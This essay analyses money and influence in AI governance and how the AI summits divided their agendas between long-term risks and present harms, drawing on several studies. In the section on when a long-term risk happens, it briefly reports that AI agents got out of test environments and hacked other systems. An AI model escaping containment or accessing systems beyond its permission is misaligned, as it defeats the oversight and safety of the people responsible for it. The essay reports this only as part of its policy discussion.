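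The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows non-profits to cover the salaries of people working temporarily in government. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. Lazzaro described the influence as covert, with Silicon Valley working on officials from the inside.

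Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its 2022 class. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the relationship had been "really hands-off". He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and that it would refuse money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that people who had worked at AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them.

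Several facts support this account. Fellows have audited AI tools for bias and helped run a programme of free COVID-19 tests. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

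Horizon's rules make it unlikely that a donor told fellows what to say, but Horizon could still have chosen people who already shared a donor's views, though it says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Open Philanthropy may have supported the programme because it expected people who understood AI to take its risks seriously. A survey of all applicants before selection would show whether accepted and rejected applicants held different views, and a second survey a year later would show whether the fellowship had changed anyone's mind.

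Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever they end up advising. His objection concerns whether Congress should accept that conflict of interest, so Horizon's evidence about the range of its fellows' opinions does little to answer it.

Companies also paid for fellows. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) describes six scientists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate for a year. Some had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the programme's operating funds. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra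 technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to attempt the most extreme forms of regulation.

Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had a fellow from the association and a fellow supported by Open Philanthropy at around the same time. If either senator had changed position on AI that autumn, a critic of companies could have attributed the change to the association's fellow, and a critic of effective altruism could have attributed it to the other. The senator's party, voters or the news could also have explained the change.

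Congress also had reason to accept the help because it lacked AI expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes this lack as continuing in 2026, leaving politicians reliant on industry briefings and outside fellows. An office where nobody understands AI may listen more closely to a fellow than an office with its own specialist would. Donors' influence therefore depends partly on how little Congress spends on staff.

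### Export controls as a test

Critics can investigate a more specific claim about restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls, and some people linked to Open Philanthropy worked on them. One Horizon fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on chip sales after hosting a fellow, but his office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had any part in it.

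Ben Buchanan had a larger role. He moved from CSET to the Biden White House and became one of the main architects of the controls. The Washington Examiner points out that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supported CSET, also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders rather than the public.

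Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay for his White House work, although it had paid for most of the centre he came from.

Both parties had many opponents of China's military ambitions, who wanted the controls for their own reasons. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter shows that the company liked the controls, but it gives the critics little evidence that the company obtained them, because Anthropic sent it in 2025, after the policy was in place.

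The best evidence of influence comes from Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, hired Buchanan into the White House and now runs RAND, which has also received Open Philanthropy money. In October 2023, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. People sometimes exaggerate their importance to colleagues, but Matheny was describing particular decisions and was in a position to know. If his claim is true, RAND affected policy, but it is not evidence either way about whether a donor affected RAND's analysis.

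### “Propaganda money”

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, attacked the same donors from the other side. He argued that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent about $1 billion persuading them to. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

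The poll cannot show whether the grants increased distrust of AI, because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, and in how freely people may criticise a technology that the government promotes. A better test would be to track opinion in several countries from before the grants began, check whether distrust rose most where donors spent most, and ask people what they feared. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mainly worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the subjects these donors are best known for.

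Open Philanthropy answered that it expected great benefits from AI as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It described the work it supported as thoughtful and nonpartisan. It was responding to the charge of spreading gloom, and did not address whether its grants had changed public opinion. It would be odd for it to deny having any effect, since a funder that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a problem presumably hopes to have one.

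Events since 2023 count against the idea that these donors control the debate. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) more than doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the American government moved towards deregulation and the summits moved towards innovation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the American change with some alarm. This trend does not prove that the grants had no effect, since governments might have moved faster in that direction without them, and companies were spending heavily too. Five technology giants spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

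NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* discusses a New York Times investigation that found Sacks had helped make policies that benefited his friends and many of his technology investments. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't make his argument about donors wrong, just as a foundation grant doesn't make a warning about AI wrong.

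Similar attacks continued in 2026, when the New York Post publicised the Bull Moose Project's inflated totals for spending on AI risks. A blog post written in response, Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the newspaper's presentation deceptive. Even an accurate total would have measured only what donors spent.

### Research on company influence

Researchers have studied companies more systematically than they have studied foundations. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. None worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time.

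The researchers count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad law that companies had nothing to do with is not capture, and neither is a good law they helped write.

In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. They named advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. In nine, they named what the paper calls information management, such as withholding facts about how a model works. They mentioned donations and gifts in only four.

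The examples are useful to summit organisers. Companies hold workshops where they suggest to officials which risks matter most. They publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for regulation. They also steer discussions towards technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room. A former congressional staffer compared debating them on these details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

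The same staffer offered the selection explanation for company money, saying that companies do not need to pay academics to change their minds because they can fund those who already sincerely hold views that suit them. Defenders of foundations make the same argument. If it clears a foundation's grantees of the charge of selling their opinions, it also clears a company's.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible methods of influence before asking which were the most relevant, so they may have named some that they would not otherwise have thought of. The sample was also small and not random. The figures show how many experts thought a method important, not how often companies used it or how well it worked. Companies could try agenda-setting often and still achieve less than with a single donation that decided a vote.

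The interviewees also disagreed about the public interest. They suggested 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one most of them mentioned. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say which outcomes would count as capture. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened.

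Wei was a fellow at RAND, and the paper acknowledges gifts from unnamed "RAND supporters". This tie is worth recording by the standards that critics apply to Horizon's fellows. A sceptic might also notice that the study covers harmful influence by companies but not by foundations. However, the researchers state that limit openly, and their caution about capture suggests they were not trying to make companies look as bad as possible.

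Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news articles instead of interviews in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, political donations, sponsorship of events and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They identified 249 cases.

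The number is often easy to misread because the articles came from two sources. The researchers had collected 25 of them for their own discussions about regulation. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Birhane and colleagues' summary for the public describes all 100 as coming from those periods, but the paper says this only of the Reuters articles. The two groups produced quite different results:

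| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Cases per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that report lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that report officials moving to or from companies | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |

People who study corporate influence naturally save articles about it. The Reuters sample is more representative, but it was also filtered. The researchers searched for news about AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, kept Reuters articles with words such as "antitrust", "Musk" and "summit" in their titles, and then chose relevant ones by hand. Many of the articles are therefore about disputes around the time of a summit, not the summit itself.

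Deciding what counted as capture was difficult too. Before discussion, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on none in 35. Discussion can correct mistakes, but different researchers might have reached a different consensus. One of the mechanisms is a government "adopting industry framing". A minister who calls a rule red tape could count, even if he had held that view for decades before any AI company existed.

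Articles from around the Paris summit contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive, or journalists may have become more interested in their behaviour, and the count doesn't show which.

Birhane and colleagues say their work is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers add that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, although they think one hints at the other. Their list of mechanisms is still a good guide to what an auditor should look for. It would be more useful if someone applied it to foundations and governments, since researchers who look only for corporate influence will not find any other kind.

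Neither study traces a company's request through to a change in the law. The interviews show what informed people believe, and the articles show what journalists thought worth reporting. A company could appear in both even if ministers rejected every argument it made, and a company that won a concession in a private meeting could be missing from both.

### What medicine can measure

Medical researchers have better evidence about sponsorship because they can compare many similar studies. When a company pays for a trial of its own drug, other people have often tested similar drugs with public money. Each trial also has a result that readers can classify as favourable or unfavourable.

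*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviews this evidence for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. It covers 75 papers, each comparing groups of drug or device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so.

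The review also checked whether poor methods explained the difference. On most standard measures of quality, the sponsored studies were no worse, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies might still have compared their treatments with weak rivals, or left unfavourable results unpublished.

Selection is a possible explanation here too, since companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed. This might explain better results, but it would not explain the review's finding that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

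Even this evidence is a weak guide to any single trial, because many sponsored studies are accurate and many independent ones are wrong. A reader who knows only that a company paid for a trial has a reason to look more closely at its methods. Knowing that a summit guest has a dominant funder is likewise a reason to look more closely at what the guest says.

Researchers cannot run a trial of summit guests, but they could borrow blind scoring from trials. Suppose 200 organisations send written comments on a draft declaration. Two people who do not know who funds each organisation could score its comments on a few questions, such as whether they ask for binding tests of new models. The researchers would then compare the scores of organisations with different main funders and, where possible, each organisation's scores before and after its first large grant.

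Comparing what groups said before and after they were funded would help separate influence from selection. If a company's grantees had opposed binding tests for years before it funded them, the company chose them for their views or at least did not change those views. If they supported tests until the grant arrived and then went quiet, while similar groups kept asking for tests, the money would be a much better explanation than selection.

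This study would measure what organisations said. To find out whether the organisations affected the declaration, the researchers would also need its successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change. Hosts have these documents but seldom publish them.

### A test for any claim of influence

A reader who comes across a claim that money influenced a summit or a law can ask six questions:

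1. **What changed?** Look for a sentence in a text, a decision or a name on the list of speakers. "Influence" alone is too vague to check.
2. **Did the money come first?** A grant cannot have caused an opinion that the person had already published, though it may have helped the opinion reach more people.
3. **What connects the money to the change?** There should be a meeting, a draft or a person who could have had that effect.
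4. **What did similar people without the money say?** If they said the same, the funder probably did not change anyone's mind.
5. **What else happened at the time?** An election or a new model may explain the change better.
6. **Would the same evidence convince you about a funder you like?** If not, it should not convince you about this one.

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state laws on AI. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

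The link between the money and the people is clear, since the aides were helping to write a federal bill and spent time with companies that had a stake in it. The trip gave the companies access that most campaigners could not afford. This does not yet show that the bill changed. To establish that, a reader would need to compare drafts from before and after the trip and find out what the aides' bosses had already said about state laws. The case for influence would be strong if a clause overriding those laws appeared only after the trip, in wording that one of the companies had suggested, but the trip could not have introduced a clause that was already in the earlier draft.

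## Dividing the agenda between long-term risks and present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit said people worried about future AI had taken over the agenda. After Paris and New Delhi, some of those people complained that the hosts had dropped their subject. An outsider can check such claims by adding up the summit time spent on each kind of risk.

### Classifying the sessions

1. Get the programme, with the length of each session.
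2. Before reading the session descriptions, write down what counts as a long-term risk and what counts as a present harm.
3. Put each session under long-term risks, present harms, both or neither. "Neither" covers subjects such as investment or access to computing power.
4. Ask a second person to do the same without seeing the first person's answers, then discuss the differences.
5. Add up the hours. Count mixed sessions as half and half, then entirely as one kind, then entirely as the other, to show how much the result depends on them.

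The first day at Bletchley had eight roundtables. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) give no session lengths, so each roundtable counts equally here.

| Roundtable | Group | Main subjects in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | Long-term | Help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Long-term | Abilities that developers do not foresee |
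| 3. Loss of control | Long-term | Future systems that evade human oversight |
| 4. Integration into society | Present | Democracy, human rights, fairness, privacy |
| 5. What developers should do | Long-term | Safety policies for increasingly capable models |
| 6. What national policymakers should do | Both | Misuse, loss of control and "wider societal harms" |
| 7. What the international community should do | Both | Global safety and narrower inequalities |
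| 8. What scientists should do | Both | Off switches, risks of current models, concentrated power |

Four of the eight roundtables were on long-term risks, one was on present harms and three covered both. Long-term risks probably had about twice as much of the day as present harms, with 69% of the sessions if each mixed one counts as half. Their share could range from 50% to 88%, depending on how the mixed sessions are divided.

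Another reader might reclassify the misuse roundtable as "both" because, according to its summary, GPT-4 and similar models already made some attacks slightly easier. The share for long-term risks, counting half of each "both" item, would then fall to 63%.

The scientists' roundtable shows why an auditor should read the record as well as the programme. One of the four points in the summary is about the existing risks of current models, and another is about concentrated power and the need to hear from the public. The advance description mentioned technical solutions for frontier AI safety, which sounds like a session on long-term risks.

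Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit, disliked this division. He told a UK parliamentary committee that some people called bias and election interference short-term risks, but that "we should think of all these things as short term". He counted them all as dimensions of safety. His point about the word "safety" is fair, but the agenda was still uneven, with four roundtables on long-term risks and one on present harms. The chair's summary from the UK government has a similar emphasis. It reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and that there was also "substantive discussion" of wider effects on society.

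The New Delhi summit was too big to classify this way without a team. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) describes an analysis of its 793 public events that included a rough keyword count. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the high-level plenary sessions. A keyword count is quick, but it can miss a session on "inclusive growth" that spends an hour on biased hiring software. Still, judging by this count, a large part of the programme probably belongs in the "neither" column, which is why that column matters.

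### From safety to action to impact

In 2023 the complaints came from groups that work on present harms, including the signatories of the open letter to the Prime Minister. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other important harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, privacy and labour rights.

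The UK government had left these problems to other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The AI Now Institute observes that technology chief executives attend the summits but "studiously" ignore other international forums, so leaving discrimination to the OECD also meant discussing it without them. This division of labour would be reasonable if the other bodies could get the same people to attend.

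The Seoul summit kept the focus on safety. Companies there promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. France then shifted the focus to economic opportunity at the Paris summit. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and the last day included a business event for thousands of entrepreneurs, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

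At the Paris summit, the complaints came from safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio said that the science called for leaders to take major risks much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity", the phrase that the open letter had used about Bletchley. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and Stuart Russell told the Financial Times that innovation was impossible without safety, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration.

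About 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Tegmark blamed the weakness of the text. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reports that Britain cited national security concerns, which partly fits Tegmark's explanation. The American vice-president warned delegates in Paris against too much regulation, so a stronger text is unlikely to have persuaded his government to sign.

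The Tech Policy Press commentary welcomed the change, arguing that speculative risks had always distracted from urgent ones. But most people who worked on those urgent risks did not welcome it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address real-world harms. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned that AI was likely to displace many millions of workers within five years. Müller and Spielkamp, however, concluded in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that one present-day subject, the sustainability of AI itself, was now an established topic in international politics.

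Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect feared that its seven working groups would dilute the work begun at Bletchley. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, rejected the criticism in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He said that safety remained "on the table", and one of the seven groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. But he also said that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and that "the worst has not come true".

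Miailhe's colleague Cyrus Hodes made a similar complaint during the summit. "The word safety keeps missing from the title", he said in *Global Leaders Unite in Delhi to Forge AI Safety Cooperation Framework*, and he feared that safety was missing from the agenda too. The outcome partly supported his concern. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI and that the companies' promises were much milder than those from Seoul. It adds that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, so the earlier focus on safety had achieved less than the earlier summits' texts suggest.

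In New Delhi, Russell instead criticized governments. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let companies play "Russian roulette" with everyone on earth, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). He said he had come to the summit to help governments understand the danger.

Human rights groups also criticized the summit. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Amnesty International complained that the summit glossed over surveillance and discrimination in India, and that serious engagement with civil society was "woefully absent from the start".

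Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) disputed the claim that safety had disappeared. It said participants had discussed documented harms involving language, bias, jobs and online safety instead of "killer robots". Mozilla's account and Gupta's can both be right, because Mozilla's covered a week of sessions and side events, while Gupta looked at the titles of the most prominent meetings. Participants in New Delhi may have discussed present harms for many hours, but very little with heads of government.

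### The distraction argument

The claim that long-term risks distract from present harms is older than the summits. Applied to a summit, it has four premises:

1. Summit time is scarce.
2. Time for long-term risks comes out of time for present harms.
3. People whom AI harms now have a stronger claim to that time than people whom it may harm later.
4. The guest list causes the imbalance.

The conclusion is that hosts should invite more people who work on present harms and fewer who work on long-term risks.

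At a summit with 793 public events, time with people who can make decisions is much scarcer than time on the programme. Gupta points out that New Delhi had a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but nothing of similar standing for labour leaders or human rights defenders. Alanoca and Okolo describe a panel on which Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society. The organisers had put the panel in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. An auditor should therefore count the hours with ministers separately from the rest, because those hours are scarce.

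The second premise holds within a fixed programme. If Britain had replaced the roundtable on unpredictable advances with one on jobs, present harms would have gained a session. But present harms do not always gain when long-term risks get less attention. In Paris and New Delhi, much of the attention went to investment and national AI industries instead. Sinha (2026) argues in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that both hosts treated the summits as trade events. New Delhi's "democratisation" theme did not create more space for rights, privacy or non-discrimination.

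Fear of the long-term risks of advanced AI helped persuade Britain to hold a summit. Without that fear, there might have been no summit, rather than one that gave a larger share of the day to the roundtable on integration into society.

The case for prioritizing present harms is strongest when the harm is serious and somebody could stop it. Amnesty International found that an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana had excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. An official could restore that support this month, so it is hard to tell these people to wait while ministers discuss a danger that may never arise.

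Future people cannot attend a summit, sign an open letter or sue. If hosts give time only to those who can show an injury, the agenda will always leave out the interests of people born in 2050, whatever is at stake for them. A catastrophe could also kill people alive today, including people in Telangana.

Some severe risks also require action before there are any victims. Participants in Bletchley's roundtable on unpredictable advances pointed out that nobody can withdraw an openly available model after its release, even if it turns out to have dangerous abilities. Discussing release rules at that point does little good. The same reasoning applies to some present harms. A national facial recognition system is much easier to stop before the police have bought the cameras and come to rely on them. Urgency therefore depends on how hard a decision is to reverse, as well as on when the damage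 occurs.

The last premise is the weakest. Britain chose its scope before it settled most of the guest list, so the theme shaped the list at least as much as the reverse. The New Delhi summit is a useful test, because its declaration left out frontier AI even though people who warn about advanced AI attended. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI with general human abilities could arrive within five years.

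Who organises the sessions may matter more than who attends them. Gupta reports that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the events in New Delhi, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. A trade union would probably do more for its concerns by proposing and chairing one session with ministers than by having five guests in the audience.

Even if these objections hold, hosts should at least reserve some of the time with decision-makers for present harms, because otherwise nothing guarantees that those harms will get any. Hosts could take this time from investment announcements instead of from long-term risks.

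### What headlines do to public concern

Part of the distraction argument is that people who read about extinction may stop caring about bias or job losses, and politicians may then follow public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results later.

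| | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect participants' answers.

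Participants in Study 1 then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in Study 2 separately rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they occurred. Those in Study 3 rated all three. The next table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. "Clear" means that the difference was significant at the usual 5% level after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and without the correction, chance alone would make three or four look significant.

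| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, just short of clear | +0.11, not clear |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about what AI might do to humanity. In Study 1, the headlines also made people more worried about immediate harms, rather than distracting them from those harms. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and considered AI more capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

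The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 did not replicate the drop, and the difference it found was small, in the opposite direction, and well within what chance would produce.

This makes a general effect unlikely, but the drop may still reflect a real effect in some groups or conditions. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect limited to Britain could have gone unnoticed in Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated every statement about a type of risk, while those in Study 2 rated only one. The researchers' conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is safer than the unqualified claim in their title. The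 experiments also measured people's answers soon after they read five headlines, and months of news may have a different effect.

Even a perfect version of these experiments would not settle the argument about agendas. Someone can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, so concern about both can grow at once. But an organiser with a 12-hour programme who gives two more hours to loss of control has to take two hours from something else.

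The experiments weaken the excuse that politicians must neglect present harms because alarming headlines have made voters stop caring about them. Researchers could test the effect on summits more directly by showing the same headlines to conference planners and asking them to divide 12 hours among six subjects. If planners who read about extinction gave less time to discrimination and jobs than the others did, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim.

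### AlgorithmWatch and the defence of long-term risks

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a more philosophical version of the complaint in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and agrees that future people matter. But they reject a debate in which superintelligence crowds out everything else, which they blame on three habits of thought.

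Technological determinism is the habit of treating very powerful AI as inevitable. Once people accept that it is coming, they ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it. The second habit is false precision. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people then counts as 80 million deaths. Including a trillion people who would otherwise have been born raises the figure above ten billion. A welfare system that wrongly cuts off 100,000 families will always rank lower, even though the 1% is a personal judgment and the 100,000 might be a count.

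Loi and colleagues call the third habit the illusion of neutrality. The calculation leaves out dignity and rights, which are hard to quantify, yet it seems politically neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They also think the calculation underrates slow routes to disaster. For example, rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate when a real threat arrives.

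They argue that genuine dialogue is impossible while these frameworks dominate, because one side's method will always override the other's concerns. This would be right if everyone who worried about severe risks based their case on trillions of future people, but many do not.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends attention to severe risks without that calculation. Price starts from the engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the real risk was nearer one in 100.

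Price estimates that about one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident. A risk to the whole species should be at least that small before we stop worrying about it. Dismissing the danger therefore requires extreme confidence, but showing that it is plausible enough is sufficient to justify investigating it. Price also quotes an argument that decisions made now may severely limit later choices.

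Price accepts the general objection that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe, but says it does not apply to AI, where the estimated chance of disaster is far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. AlgorithmWatch would say this is only an opinion. Price agrees that such numbers are imprecise and contested, but thinks we have nothing better when we have to decide.

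Price argues persuasively that loss of control belongs on a summit programme. The low bar Price sets for taking a risk seriously is less help in deciding how many hours the topic should get. Price also wants both kinds of risk addressed together, so in practice this position is closer to AlgorithmWatch's than either title suggests.

Loi and colleagues also argue that long-term risks suit technology companies because they do not threaten current profits. This is only partly true, because the summary of Bletchley's roundtable on loss of control mentions possible restrictions on frontier development and even a pause, and the promises made in Seoul could stop a company from releasing a profitable model. Either would be expensive if anyone enforced it. But so far the measures have been voluntary and some companies have not kept to them, which is closer to what AlgorithmWatch would predict.

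### When a long-term risk happens

According to the Bletchley summary on loss of control, the AI systems of 2023 were "relatively easily controlled". They needed a person to prompt them, generally failed to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the outside world. It was therefore reasonable at the time to class loss of control as a long-term risk.

Separating long-term risks from present harms is less reasonable now. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents were not catastrophes, and they do not prove that AI will escape human control for good. But because they have already happened, a minister who wanted to discuss only present harms would have to include them.

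Other subjects have moved in the opposite direction. Job losses and election interference are on most lists of present harms, yet both could become much worse as models improve. An auditor can classify a session under "both" if the harm it covers has already happened and more capable AI would make it much worse. The auditor should also record the date of the definitions, because a classification from 2023 will be out of date by the Geneva summit.

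### Subjects that serve both sides

Incident reporting is the most obvious shared subject. Companies and public bodies would have to tell an independent office when an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did, and the office would look for patterns and warn others. The same form could cover an agent that broke out of a test and a welfare system that stopped payments to eligible families. Ministers would need to agree on what counts as serious, how soon to report it and how much to publish. They would probably disagree most about publication, since companies may fear lawsuits and some security flaws are dangerous to reveal before they are fixed.

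Outside testing also has support on both sides. Before Bletchley, the policy researcher Michael Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that testing models before release could address hypothetical risks "while also keeping people safe in the here-and-now". At the summit, participants in the developers' roundtable called for standard tests from trusted third parties. Participants in the roundtable on society wanted tests to include social effects and to continue once models are in use. One institute could check both whether a model helps to design a pathogen and whether it gives worse advice to poorer users. It would need similar access to the model for both tests but different staff.

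Monitoring AI systems after release is a third possibility. After the Paris summit, researchers including Bengio and Tegmark came together around a list of shared priorities, the Singapore Consensus, which includes monitoring systems in use and being ready to intervene. Tegmark said the Americans and the Chinese both agreed on the work, according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). That makes monitoring a promising subject for a summit where the two governments agree on little else.

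A host with 12 hours of ministers' time could divide it like this:

| Session | Group | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both | 2 |
| Outside testing before release | Both | 2 |
| Monitoring and withdrawing systems after release | Both | 1 |
| Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | Long-term | 2 |
| Jobs and working conditions | Present | 1 |
| Discrimination and surveillance | Present | 1 |
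| Access to computing power and support for more languages | Neither | 1 |
| Negotiating the declaration | Neither | 2 |

If the shared sessions split their time evenly, each kind of risk gets four and a half hours. If they all focus on one kind, it gets seven hours and the other gets two. The host can make this less likely by asking the chair of every shared session to start with two real cases, one of each kind. A session on outside testing might start with a model that helped with a cyberattack and a hiring tool that rejected qualified women.

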